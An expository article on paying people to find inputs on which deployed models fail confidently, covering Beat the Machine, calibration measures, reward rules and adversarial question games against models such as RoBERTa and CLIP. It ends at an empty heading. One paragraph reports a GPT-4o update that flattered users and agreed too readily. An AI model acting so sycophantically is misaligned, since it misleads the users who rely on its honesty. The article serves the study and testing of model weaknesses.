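# Paying people to find the inputs on which a deployed model fails

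## What a blind spot is and why ordinary testing misses it

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples whose right answers they already know, and report the share it gets right. This catches common mistakes but can miss a whole kind of input on which the model fails, because that kind is rare or nobody thought to include it. Since about 2011, researchers and companies have also paid, challenged or invited people to look for such inputs. A person who searches for them is a finder, and a validator is someone else who judges whether a reported failure is real. A bounty is a reward that the organiser promises in advance for any failure that meets published conditions.

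Most of the early work concerned classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog for a photograph, or hateful or harmless for a web page. A classifier normally gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* points out that people often use this score to decide how far to trust the prediction. An error at 0.99 is therefore likely to do more harm than one at 0.55, which somebody has probably double-checked. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) describe a rational user who takes the fewest precautions where the score is highest and is therefore harmed most by mistakes there.

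*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) takes its terms for such errors from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. A known unknown is an input that a model gets wrong, or may get wrong, with low confidence, while an unknown unknown is one that it gets wrong with high confidence. The threshold for high confidence is a choice, and several later experiments on two-class models set it at only 0.65.

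### The white dog

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. The photographs also show noses, whiskers and eyes, which would help, but a model that relies on colour alone gets every training example right. If a user then submits a photograph of a white dog, the model labels it a cat with high confidence.

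The confidence is high because the picture looks nothing like a dog on the one feature this model uses. The next white dog will get the same label. A blind spot is a describable kind of input, such as white dogs, on which a model fails systematically. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines it in nearly the same way, as a subset of the data that shares some concept a human can understand and on which the classifier does significantly worse. Maurer and Bennette apply the phrase to confident errors in general, but the narrower sense is more useful here. If the model labels one badly lit photograph of a black dog as a cat with 0.9 confidence, that photograph is an unknown unknown, but one picture gives no reason to think the model fails on a whole kind of picture.

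Lakkaraju and colleagues trace unknown unknowns to a mismatch between the training data and the cases a model is used on. That data may have been unbalanced from the start, the world may have changed since the data was collected, or the task may have shifted slightly. They also assume that the resulting errors cluster in particular regions of the input space. A search for blind spots depends on this assumption, because if confident errors fell at random, finding one would not help to find the next.

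Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, built a version of the pet example with real photographs. They split 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs into training and test halves, removed the black cats from the training half, and trained a small image classifier. The confident errors their search found were mostly dogs with light fur, or dogs against a light background, which the classifier had labelled as cats. Its accuracy was 81% on both a held-out tenth of the training half and the test half, so comparing the two figures would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, a classifier labelled colour photographs of faces as male or female with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 81% when they converted the test photographs to grey. A labelled test set can reveal a drop like that, but only if somebody has thought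 to include grey photographs.

### Twenty thousand pages for one miss

A developer who does not know what to include can label a random sample of whatever the model has processed. Attenberg and colleagues show with a small calculation why this goes badly when the important class is rare. Their classifier looks for hate speech on web pages, so that advertisers can keep their advertisements off them. Suppose that 0.1% of pages are hateful and that the classifier mislabels 5% of each class. In a random sample of 20,000 pages:

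- 20 pages are hateful, and the classifier passes 5% of them as harmless, which is 1 page;
- 19,980 pages are harmless, and the classifier flags 5% of them as hateful, which is 999 pages.

(Attenberg and colleagues wrote "95% error rate" in this example. The sum works only with 95% accuracy, which is evidently what they meant.)

An inspector therefore reads 20,000 pages, on average, to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and meets about 1,000 false alarms on the way. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the inspector needs to read about 60,000 pages. The yield, measured as confirmed failures divided by inspections, looks respectable at 1 in 20 if every error counts, but it is only 1 in 20,000 if just the missed hate speech counts. Reading only the pages that the classifier passed saves very little, because about 19,000 of the 20,000 remain. In practice the search takes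 even more reading, because Attenberg and colleagues put the real share of hateful pages far below 0.1% and note that a reliable label often takes more than one reader.

All this finds a single missed page, and pages in a blind spot are rarer still. Hate speech has its own rare kinds; the paper mentions real pages expressing hatred of dwarves and of data miners. Suppose one such kind makes up 1% of hateful pages and the classifier misses every page of it. That kind would account for a fifth of all missed hate speech, yet a random sample would contain only one example per 100,000 pages. Fixing the fault completely would raise overall accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice on a test report. Across a billion pages, however, the fault would leave advertisements beside 10,000 pages of hate speech.

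### Checking the doubtful cases

With yields like these, developers commonly stop sampling at random and send people the predictions with the lowest confidence. This is uncertainty sampling, a standard method in active learning, the field that studies which examples are most worth labelling. It finds errors, often many, and these low-confidence errors can be useful for improving a model.

Reviewing the inputs a model is unsure about finds known unknowns. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, describe the routine: if the model is unsure whether a photograph shows a cat, a person checks it, and if the model is sure, nobody does. When the least certain cases are reviewed first, a white dog labelled "cat" with 0.98 confidence is near the back of the queue, and a bigger budget helps only once reviewers have checked nearly everything ahead of it. Attenberg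 and colleagues complain that such strategies look "exactly where we don't want to look" when the goal is to find confident errors.

Some errors come to light by themselves once a model is in use. When a bank's model misses a fraudulent card payment, the customer sees the charge and calls the bank. When a marketing model picks the wrong people, they don't buy. But when a hate-speech classifier misses a hateful page, an advertisement runs on it, and usually nobody tells the company. The classifier can operate for years without any record of what it missed, because that record would need the true label, which only a person who looks at the page can supply.

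### How many confident errors to expect

Suppose that a finder does turn up an error at 0.95. It is tempting to conclude that something is wrong with the model. Not necessarily. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, and a perfectly calibrated model satisfies, for every score p,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p.

A calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the predictions it makes with 0.95 confidence and on 30% of those it makes with 0.70 confidence. Users may still want to know about these errors, but their number matches what the confidence scores implied.

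Maurer and Bennette raised this against the earlier search methods that counted any error above 0.65 as a discovery. Among a calibrated model's predictions at 0.65, 35% are wrong, so a search could collect a fine haul of "unknown unknowns" by sampling just above the line and learn nothing about the model. They proposed to look for overconfidence, the amount by which a model's confidence exceeds its actual rate of correct answers. Their measure, the standardized discovery ratio, adapts one that biostatisticians use to compare deaths among patients with the deaths that the patients' initial risks would predict:

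standardized discovery ratio = errors found ÷ sum of (1 − confidence) over all the predictions inspected.

Suppose an inspector labels 100 predictions, each made with 0.95 confidence. The expected number of errors is 5. The ratio of observed to expected errors is 1 if the inspector finds 5 errors and 4 if the inspector finds 20. In a sample this small, the ratio varies by chance. A perfectly calibrated model would produce ten or more errors, a ratio of 2 or higher, about 3% of the time.

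Calibration can also hide a blind spot because it is an average over everything that receives a given score. In another invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 photographs with a score of 0.95 and gets 50 wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. But 50 of the photographs show white dogs, and the classifier gets 40 of those wrong. Its error rate is 80% on white dogs and about 1% on everything else. A finder who searches only for white dogs will record a ratio of 16, because the score implies an error rate of 5%, on a model that an auditor has correctly certified as calibrated.

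This is why the ratio has to be interpreted carefully. Bennette and colleagues prove that if the inspected predictions are a random sample and the expected ratio is above 1, then the model is overconfident at some score. They warn that the proof does not cover predictions chosen by a search, for which a high ratio only suggests overconfidence. Their own results resemble the invented case. Their recalibrated cat-and-dog classifier showed very little overconfidence overall, yet over its first 20 inspections their search algorithm found errors at about four times the rate the scores implied. So a well-calibrated model can still have a blind spot, but a single confident error is not enough to establish one. Establishing one requires describing the kind of input and comparing the failure rate within it with the rate the scores predicted.

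### Systems that write text or make images

These definitions require one correct label for each input and a score attached to the output, which classifiers have but chatbots and image generators lack. A request for advice, for example, has many acceptable replies. A language model does compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial providers often withhold these probabilities.

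The simplest substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 commercial models on 200 four-choice questions. They computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives a score of 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, and five of the fifteen did worse than this baseline. The researchers designed the questions to provoke overconfidence (one asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book), so the scores do not apply to everyday use.

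*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, found that the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. Overconfidence was worst on hard tasks, and on easy ones the models tended to understate their accuracy. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability of being right was 9.6%.

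The problem persists in a newer model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 0.617 over 87 problems, but it solved only 9. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, since the model solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 0.75 or above and 5 of the other 70. The model had picked the problems itself, and it estimated its chances before attempting them, which is not quite the same as scoring a finished answer.

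Researchers with access to a model's internals can use other stand-ins for confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tried the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. They used open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, and questions that each model could answer correctly but got wrong after a slight change to the prompt. Between 10% and 40% of those wrong answers had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Language models clearly make confident errors, as classifiers do, but none of these measures is reliable enough to define what counts as one.

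It is safer to define failure without a confidence score. For a system that generates text or images, a failure is an output that a validator judges to break a written criterion, such as a reply containing a falsehood or a violent picture generated from a harmless prompt. A blind spot is then a describable kind of input on which the system systematically breaks the criterion. This definition either drops the requirement of high confidence or replaces it with the absence of anything that would have warned the user, such as a hedge or a refusal.

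The drawback of this definition is that somebody has to think of the criterion. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

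### What people can add

Those testers noticed something that no test existed for, and people's ability to do this is the main argument for involving them. Panos Ipeirotis, one of the inventors of Beat the Machine, told the NYU Center for Data Science that machines work under an implicit closed-world assumption, limited to the data at hand, whereas people can come up with examples missing from the data. At the time, he was building a system to detect misconduct in financial institutions. The data already included past cases, so his team asked independent financial analysts to devise cases that nobody had caught yet.

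People can contribute both knowledge of the world and new inputs. Anyone can see that a white dog is a dog, and most people could guess that a classifier trained on black dogs might misclassify it. That guess helps even if the finder may only choose among existing pictures, as in the contest that Aroyo and Paritosh ran on a public image collection. But if the collection has no white dogs, no search of it will expose the fault, however good the algorithm. A finder who is free to submit anything can photograph one. In the hate-speech problem, the finder can likewise search the whole web instead of waiting for the right page to appear in a sample. Attenberg and colleagues reported that untrained people, given a suitable reward, did this with apparent ease.

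## A complete search from start to finish: the Beat the Machine experiments

Beat the Machine began with an advertising company, AdSafe Media, which needed classifiers to keep its clients' advertisements off unsuitable web pages. In the workshop slides *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) mentions an airline that wanted no advertisements beside stories of plane crashes and a fast-food chain that wanted none on pages about obesity. The team had only days to build a model for requests like these, so it paid people online to search the web for example pages of each kind and trained classifiers on those pages.

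This worked for a while. But the workers had no reason to look for anything new, and they eventually sent in pages much like those the team already had. The classifiers stopped improving. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of its training data, still gave excellent results, because the held-back pages had the same gaps as the rest. The classifiers failed with high confidence on pages unlike any in the collection.

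Beat the Machine paid workers to find pages that the classifier would get wrong, rather than typical pages. Attenberg and colleagues compare this to a company hiring hackers to break into its own systems. They tried it on two web-page classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, and note that these were not necessarily in production at any company. An extended account appeared in the *Journal of Data and Information Quality* in 2015, but the figures below come from the 2011 paper.

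### Four designs

In the first design, finders submitted the addresses of web pages they thought the classifier would get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every 5 addresses, whether or not the classifier was wrong, and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. Validators labelled each page, and an error was confirmed if their label differed from the classifier's.

The team kept finders and validators apart to make cheating harder. Finders came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums. The team hired and trained validators through oDesk, a marketplace for freelance work, and used student interns as validators in the experiments reported below. Ipeirotis describes one Mechanical Turk worker who labelled 99% of pornographic sites as suitable for a general audience. A validator like that would have rejected nearly every pornographic page that the model had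 really missed.

The problem with this design was that validators took from a few minutes to a few hours, and finders did not know whether they were playing well while they waited.

The second design therefore ran the classifier as soon as a finder entered an address. The finder saw the classification, was asked whether it was correct, and then decided whether to submit the page. A submission earned provisional points, which turned into money once the validators had agreed.

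The bonus was the same for false alarms and misses, so finders now collected false alarms, which were easier to find, even though the team wanted misses. In the hate-speech example of the previous section, the classifier makes 999 false alarms for every hateful page it misses, so anyone who looks through the pages it has flagged will soon find a harmless one.

Some finders also cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting every time that the classifier was wrong. This cost them nothing and could earn them money. If validators wrongly upheld, say, one false claim in a hundred, each false claim would earn half a cent on average, more than twice the base pay of a fifth of a cent.

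In the third design, the team split the work into two tasks. The first was to find offensive pages that the classifier passed as harmless, and the second was to find harmless pages that it flagged as offensive. False alarms earned nothing on the first task. The system could also reject some submissions without a validator. For example, if the task was to find missed hate speech, a page that the classifier had plainly labelled as hate speech could not qualify. Validators were still needed to catch finders who submitted a harmless page that the classifier had passed and claimed that it was hateful.

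In the fourth design, the bonus for a confirmed error rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 1,000 points (50 cents) for an error made at close to 100%. Until then, every confirmed error had earned the same amount. The paper gives no formula, but a strictly proportional rule would pay 37.5 cents for an error at 75%. Finders also earned a small bonus for some pages that the classifier got right with low confidence, such as a hateful page to which it gave only a 60% chance of being hateful.

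The faults that prompted these changes are believable because the team saw them happen. The effect of each change is much harder to judge, because Attenberg and colleagues made the changes one after another and report no yields for the first three designs. If finders using the final version sent in more confident errors, the cause could be the rising bonus, the split tasks, or a few finders who had improved with practice. To separate these causes, the team would have had to assign finders at random to a flat or a rising bonus, with the same classifier and over the same weeks. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) later compared versions of their search with and without rules showing workers how the classifier decides, but they did not compare bonuses.

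### More errors per page, and worse ones

For comparison, the team used what it describes as standard practice. It divided the range of the classifier's scores into equal bands and had the student interns inspect the same number of randomly chosen pages from each band. The classifier gives most web pages a confident score, so this sample contains far more pages with uncertain scores than ordinary traffic does, and inspectors find many more errors in it than they would in a plain random sample.

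| Classifier | Errors per page inspected, sample drawn by score | Errors per page submitted, Beat the Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

Ipeirotis gives a larger figure in his slides, with an error rate on finders' pages 10 to 100 times the base rate. The two accounts could be consistent, because the base rate covers everything a classifier processes, most of it easy, while the table compares the finders' pages with a sample that already contains many errors.

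The errors people found were also worse. A quarter of them were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the comparison sample were near the classifier's decision boundary, where its confidence was low.

The table doesn't quite support Attenberg and colleagues' conclusion that Beat the Machine is the more efficient way to find problem cases, because the table's two columns count different things. An inspector has to count every page in the sample, whereas a finder sees the classifier's verdict first and can drop any page it got right. In an invented example, a finder tries 40 addresses, drops 30 and submits 10, and the validators confirm 3. The yield is 30% per submission but 7.5% per attempt, and the paper reports only submissions.

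Only 27% of the hate-speech submissions were classifier errors, which is oddly low, because a careful and honest finder who already knows the classifier's verdict should be right nearly every time. Some of the other pages may have been correct but uncertain cases, sent in for the small bonus. Others were probably attempts to cheat, and some may have been honest disagreements with the validators. The paper assumes that nobody would dispute the true label of a page once it was known, but people do differ about what is offensive. In Ipeirotis's slides, for example, AdSafe's chief executive rates 80% of general-audience sites as needing parental guidance. The 27% therefore depends at least as much on what finders chose to submit as on how often the classifier failed.

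The paper also gives percentages without saying how many pages or finders they are based on. If each method had covered 100 pages, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap for hate speech, but it could explain the gap for adult content, where a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +20 percentage points. That interval treats the pages as independent, and it would be wider if one finder had sent in dozens of similar pages, as may have happened.

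### What an error costs

Searching for a page takes longer than looking at one that somebody else has picked. The paper records neither the finders' time nor the total bill, but Ipeirotis gives a rate that permits an estimate. A student intern could label 200 websites an hour for $15, or 7.5 cents per site. Assume that interns check submissions at the same speed. For adult content, each error then costs:

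- with the sample drawn by score, about 47 cents, since an intern looks at roughly six pages to find one error;
- with Beat the Machine, up to 81 cents, made up of as much as 50 cents in bonus, 30 cents for checking four submissions, and less than a cent in base pay.

The real bonuses were smaller than 50 cents whenever the classifier was less than fully confident. But they would have to average about 16 cents for the two methods to cost the same, even before counting the small bonuses for correct but uncertain verdicts. For hate speech, the costs per error are nearly equal, at 83 cents for the sample and up to 79 cents for the finders. The higher yield therefore does not make an error cheaper to find. Finders may also have spent hours on searches that earned them nothing, and neither figure includes that unpaid time.

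The comparison is different for confident misses. If a quarter of the finders' errors were offensive pages that the model passed with full confidence, each of those cost a little over $3. At 7.5 cents a page, the 20,000 random pages in the earlier example would cost $1,500 for a single miss, which might not be a confident one. Attenberg and colleagues think that finding one error among a good production model's confident predictions may take millions of samples.

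The pages that finders tried and dropped can't explain a gap this wide. About 1 submission in 16 was a fully confident miss. Even if finders tried 100 pages for each one they submitted, they would have found one such miss per 1,600 pages, about twelve times the inspector's rate. This is good support for the paper's central claim that ordinary people can find confident errors that random sampling would hardly ever reach.

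It is less clear that they did it because of the game. A classifier that misses 5% of hateful pages will miss about 5 in any 100 that somebody collects. A person who searches the web for hate speech, without seeing the classifier's verdict or earning a bonus for errors, will therefore find misses far faster than an inspector reading pages at random. The team had already paid people to do this kind of search when it was gathering training pages. It could have measured the game's effect by running those pages through the finished classifiers and counting the errors. Without that comparison, we know that searching finds misses faster than random sampling when the important pages are rare, but not how much the challenge and the rising bonus add.

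### Oddities or blind spots

The confident errors that the finders collected might have had nothing in common. To find out, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on those errors alone, to separate offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from harmless ones that it had flagged. They reasoned that if the errors were unrelated, a classifier trained on some of them would not help classify the others.

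The new classifier, trained on the finders' errors, did well in cross-validation. A second classifier, trained and tested in the same way on pages from the comparison sample, did less well, which the team attributed to the many ambiguous cases in that sample. When the team swapped the test sets, each classifier did badly on the other's. The team concluded that the finders were exposing whole areas that the original classifier had missed and that inspecting the sample had not revealed. Later researchers have treated this as settled. Vandenhof and Law, for example, cite the work for the observation that unknown unknowns are generally systematic errors in specific regions.

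The good cross-validation result is weaker evidence than it looks. Every page in the training set was an error, so the right label was always the opposite of the original classifier's. In the earlier example, the classifier labels dark animals as dogs and light ones as cats, so its errors are white dogs and black cats. A new classifier trained only on those errors will learn the reverse rule, that light animals are dogs and dark ones are cats, and will score perfectly on any errors held back from training.

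The same could happen with web pages that have nothing in common. Suppose the original classifier adds up points for suspicious words. The pages it missed all have low totals and the pages it wrongly flagged all have high ones, whatever the reasons, so reversing the points would separate the two groups. Confident errors are easier to separate because their totals lie further apart. A reversed rule might therefore explain why the finders' errors were easy to learn and the near misses in the sample were harder.

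It does not explain the swap, though. A reversed rule should also work on the sample's errors, since the original classifier gave those the opposite of the correct label too, but it worked badly there. So the finders' pages probably had a pattern of their own, beyond the reversal.

It is hard to tell whether that pattern came from the classifier's weaknesses or from the finders' habits. Finders could take pages from anywhere on the web, and people who search in similar ways get similar results, so their pages might have differed from the sample's even where the classifier was right. The team could have checked this by running the same swap on pages that the classifier had labelled correctly. If those pages transferred well between the two sources and only the errors did not, the difference would lie in the errors. The swap also did not count how many pages, or kinds of page, both methods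 had found.

The most direct evidence for a blind spot is a remark in Ipeirotis's slides that once finders had discovered a hole, they kept probing it. His example is pornography in several languages. Anyone can describe this kind of input, and it is easy to see why a classifier trained mostly on English pages (if this one was) would miss it. The slides don't give the share of such pages that the classifier got wrong, which is needed to establish the blind spot properly.

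### Finders who return to the same hole

The remark also points to a weakness in the payment rule. Under the fourth design, the hundredth foreign-language page earned as much as the first if the classifier was equally confident about both. A finder with one good trick therefore had no reason to look for another. The same problem had spoiled the team's earlier collection of training pages. If much of the 27% yield came from finders reusing a few tricks, the figure shows how well people can repeat a success but is a poor guide to how many kinds of failure they found.

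Ipeirotis presented a three-level reward scheme to deal with this. The highest reward went to confident errors that the team could not have predicted, a medium one to confident errors in areas already known to be weak, and a low one to pages on which the classifier was unsure. Such a scheme needs a way to tell new weaknesses from known ones. A classifier trained on the errors found earlier could presumably help by predicting which pages the original would get wrong, and his slides say that the errors had become predictable in this way. However, adding the same errors to the original classifier's training data made its overall performance worse.

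The novelty of an error doesn't show how common it is. Under the 2011 rules, a finder earned 50 cents for uncovering a new kind of page, whether such pages appeared three times on the web or three million times. Ipeirotis listed a fix as work in progress. The plan was to use each newly found page as a search query, estimate from the results how common such pages are, and pay more for widespread errors.

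## Setting the reward

Finders in Beat the Machine collected false alarms as long as false alarms paid as well as misses. A payment rule sets how much a finder earns for what they submit, and finders will work out from it what to look for, whether or not the organiser intended that. An organiser can predict a rule's effect by imagining a finder who cares only about money and asking which kind of search would pay best. Real finders may also enjoy the game or take pride in the work, but an organiser can't rely on these motives.

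### Pay per try, per error and by confidence

In a hypothetical example, a confirmed error earns at most 50 cents, and every try takes the same time. A finder can look for easy errors and find one in every 4 tries, or look for hard errors and find one in every 6. The model's confidence is 0.55 when it makes an easy error and 0.98 when it makes a hard one.

| Payment rule | Easy errors, cents per try | Hard errors, cents per try |
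|---|---|---|
| 5 cents for every try | 5 | 5 |
| 50 cents for every confirmed error | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| 50 cents × confidence | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 50 cents × (2 × confidence − 1) | 1.25 | 8.0 |

With flat pay for every try, the finder has no reason to look for errors and will submit whatever is quickest. A flat bonus per error makes easy errors the better choice, but the organiser probably wants hard ones, since a user would already doubt a prediction made with 0.55 confidence. Multiplying the bonus by the model's confidence makes hard errors pay slightly more per try. If hard errors turned up once in 8 tries, however, they would pay 6.1 cents a try and the finder would go back to the easy ones.

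The margin is small because a two-class model's confidence in its prediction never falls below 0.5, so the worst error pays at most twice as much as the mildest. The rule in the last row pays nothing when confidence is 0.5 and the full amount when it is 1. Under that rule, hard errors are the better choice unless each one takes more than 38 tries.

Both scaled rules also pay for errors that the scores already predict. A calibrated model is wrong on a quarter of the predictions it makes at 0.75, so under the steeper rule a finder who submits random inputs with that score earns 6.25 cents a try on average and reveals nothing about the model. The organiser could instead adapt the standardized discovery ratio, which Maurer and Bennette did not propose as a way to pay people, and pay 1 cent ÷ (1 − confidence) for each error. That comes to 4 cents for an error at 0.75 and 50 cents for one at 0.98.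 Random submissions to a calibrated model would then earn 1 cent a try on average at every score, and a finder could earn more only by finding inputs on which the model is overconfident. The bonus needs a cap because it grows without limit as confidence approaches 1.

A bonus that rises with the severity of the failure still doesn't stop finders from repeating themselves. *WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which a Mechanical Turk worker looks at a set of pictures, writes a one-word cue and picks the pictures that go with it, such as a puppy and a full moon for "werewolf". A small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, then predicts which pictures the worker picked. The worker's score runs from 0, if the model's prediction is perfect, to 100, if it is entirely wrong. A score of 50 earns a bonus of 3 cents, and the bonus rises in steps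 to 27 cents for a score of 80 or more.

Asked how the bonus had affected them, one worker admitted to sometimes giving up on a good cue and instead writing a "performance cue", such as "human", "male" or "female", which used a known quirk of the model and almost guaranteed a win. The worker added that such cues were easy for other people to solve but not creative or interesting. Ipeirotis had noticed the same habit in Beat the Machine.

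### Paying for new kinds of failure

One way to stop finders from reusing a trick is to retrain the model so that the trick no longer works. Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) did this in *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, a game in which players wrote yes/no questions to mislead RoBERTa-Large, a language model that was small for its time. They retrained it five times on the incoming questions so that a weakness many players had exploited would no longer earn a reward. Over the same period, the accuracy of much larger models on newly written questions fell from 0.74 to 0.66. The team credits the retraining, although the players had also had more practice by then. An organiser who wants to find the faults of one particular deployed model cannot use this method, because each retraining produces a different model.

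The organiser can instead reward novelty directly. The game mode in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* (2024) gives players points for questions that differ from the existing ones. It shows them which genres the collection already covers and suggests underrepresented countries. The points reward new subjects, which are easier to measure than new kinds of failure. A self-interested player will follow the suggestions, but a question about a new country may fool the model in the same way as the last one.

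Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object to counting every find equally. Some of their reasons apply to the bonus in Beat the Machine, which paid the same for repeats and new discoveries, and the same for rare and common failures. They also point out that five finds clustered in one part of a blind spot would count as much as five that show how far it extends. On pictures of cats and dogs, they tested a search algorithm that receives a fixed reward per error, and its first five finds were mostly striped tabbies near a cage.

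Their alternative measures coverage, meaning how much of the model's failing input space the finds represent. It is a utility, a number that says how useful a set of finds is:

U = Σₓ c(x) · max over q in S of sim(x, q).

The sum runs over a sample of inputs that the model is likely to receive in use and that it confidently assigns to the class where mistakes are serious. S is the set of finds (confirmed confident errors), c(x) is the model's confidence on input x, and sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and the find q. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Each input counts as explained to the extent that it resembles the nearest find, and U is 0 while there are no finds.

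Suppose the sample contains 50 photographs of white dogs and 10 of dogs in jumpers, and the model labels all 60 as cats with 0.9 confidence. Suppose also that two different photographs have a similarity of 0.8 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

- The first white dog adds 0.9 × (1 + 49 × 0.8) = 36.2.
- A second white dog adds only 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2, because the first had already explained most of it.
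- The first dog in a jumper adds 0.9 × (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 7.4.

If every find counted equally, each of the three would add 1.

Bansal and Weld built this measure to choose which inputs a person should label next. They did not use it to pay anyone, so its use as a payment rule is an inference. An organiser could pay each finder in proportion to what a confirmed find adds. At 1 cent a point, the three finds above would earn 36 cents, 0.2 cents and 7 cents. A self-interested finder would then look for common kinds of failure that nobody had reported yet. The organiser would also know the maximum bill in advance, because U cannot exceed the sum of the confidences, which is 54 in this example.

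The rule has weaknesses too. The formula gives credit for every input near a discovered error, even if the model gets that input right, so a single error among hundreds of correct predictions would earn as much as an error in a real blind spot. If the organiser's sample has no white dogs, the first photograph of one will earn almost nothing. The similarity measure also matters. Bansal and Weld compared images by their raw pixels, so the same dog in front of a different wall might count as something new.

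A rule that pays only for new finds rewards being first. Finders will want to submit at once, perhaps before checking properly, and they need to know what others have already reported so that they don't spend hours on unpaid duplicates. Publishing the list of finds prevents this wasted work but also shows everyone which tricks work.

### When other people must get it right

A model can fail on a question simply because the question is bad. To discourage bad questions, several games pay the writer only if other people can answer correctly. In WinoGAViL, three other players try to match the writer's cue to the pictures, and the writer gets no bonus unless their average score is at least 80%.

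Talmor and colleagues deducted points as well as awarding them. A player who beat the model with a question earned 5 points, plus 4 for each of two suggested phrases used in the question, for a maximum of 13. A player who lost still earned 3 points. Other players then answered the question, and a model combined their answers into a verdict. The player who wrote the question lost 3 points if the verdict was that the question was bad, and 2 points if the verdict gave a different answer from the player's. At $4.40 for 300 points, the maximum of 13 points was worth about 19 cents.

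The writer also judged whether the model had been right, and so had an incentive to lie. If the game took off 2 points but let the writer keep the original award, a false win was worth up to 11 points and an honest loss only 3. A deduction deters such lying only if the game also cancels the award.

The 3-point penalty began partway through, along with daily messages that showed players their rejected questions. Validators' agreement with the writers' answers then rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions also became easier, with the best model's accuracy rising from 0.66 to almost 0.70. Talmor and colleagues think players had become wary of questions that might be too hard for the validators. Because everybody got the messages and the penalty at the same time, the size of each effect is unknown.

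In *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), a player writes a true or false claim based on a Wikipedia page. Another player, the voter, sees two claims and has to spot the false one. The voter can earn up to 120 points, but loses one for every second and 30 for every piece of evidence requested. If the voter answers correctly, the lost points go to the players who wrote the claims. If the voter is wrong, nobody earns anything.

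Three hypothetical claims show how this rule rewards an author. A claim that every voter gets right after giving up 40 points earns the author 40. One that half the voters get right after giving up 100 points earns 50 on average, and one that a fifth get right after giving up 110 earns 22. The claim that earns the most is therefore difficult but not impossible, which is what Eisenschlos and colleagues wanted. In the real game, voters were wrong about 20% of the time.

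But this rule pays for claims that are hard for people. The people writing claims saw which passages a simple search program would retrieve, but they could earn points without making a model fail. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) later compared people's answers to the claims with those of language models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3, and found that the claims had not been harder for models than for people since 2022. This is probably largely because models improved, since other question sets also became less difficult for them over the same years. Still, someone who wants to find a model's weaknesses should look for questions that are easy for people but hard for the model.

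Sung and colleagues propose a score, AdvScore, that rewards this gap. They first fit a statistical model, of a kind that examination boards use, to many people's and many language models' answers. It estimates how skilled each answerer is and how difficult each question is, and from these the chance that a given answerer gets a given question right. The score of a question is

AdvScore = (μ ÷ (1 + δ)) × (1 + κ).

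Here μ is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled language model does. The term δ measures how much the chances differ among the most expert people, which may indicate ambiguity. The term κ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. If skilled people succeed 80% of the time and skilled models 50%, with δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.9, the score is 0.3 ÷ 1.1 × 1.9 = 0.52. If models do better than people, the score is negative.

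The penalty for ambiguity is small. Since δ is an average deviation between probabilities, it cannot exceed 0.5, so it can lower a score by at most a third. An ambiguous question scores badly mainly because skilled people get it wrong too, which makes μ small. The score also does not account for the model's confidence, as Sung and colleagues acknowledge, so a mistake made with low confidence scores as much as one made with high confidence.

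All these rules share a drawback when the aim is to find blind spots. A wrong drug dose that only a pharmacist would notice is a serious failure, but the person who found it would earn nothing if the other players were members of the public. The people whose answers decide the payment need to know enough to recognise the failures the organiser cares about.

### Prizes, and points without money

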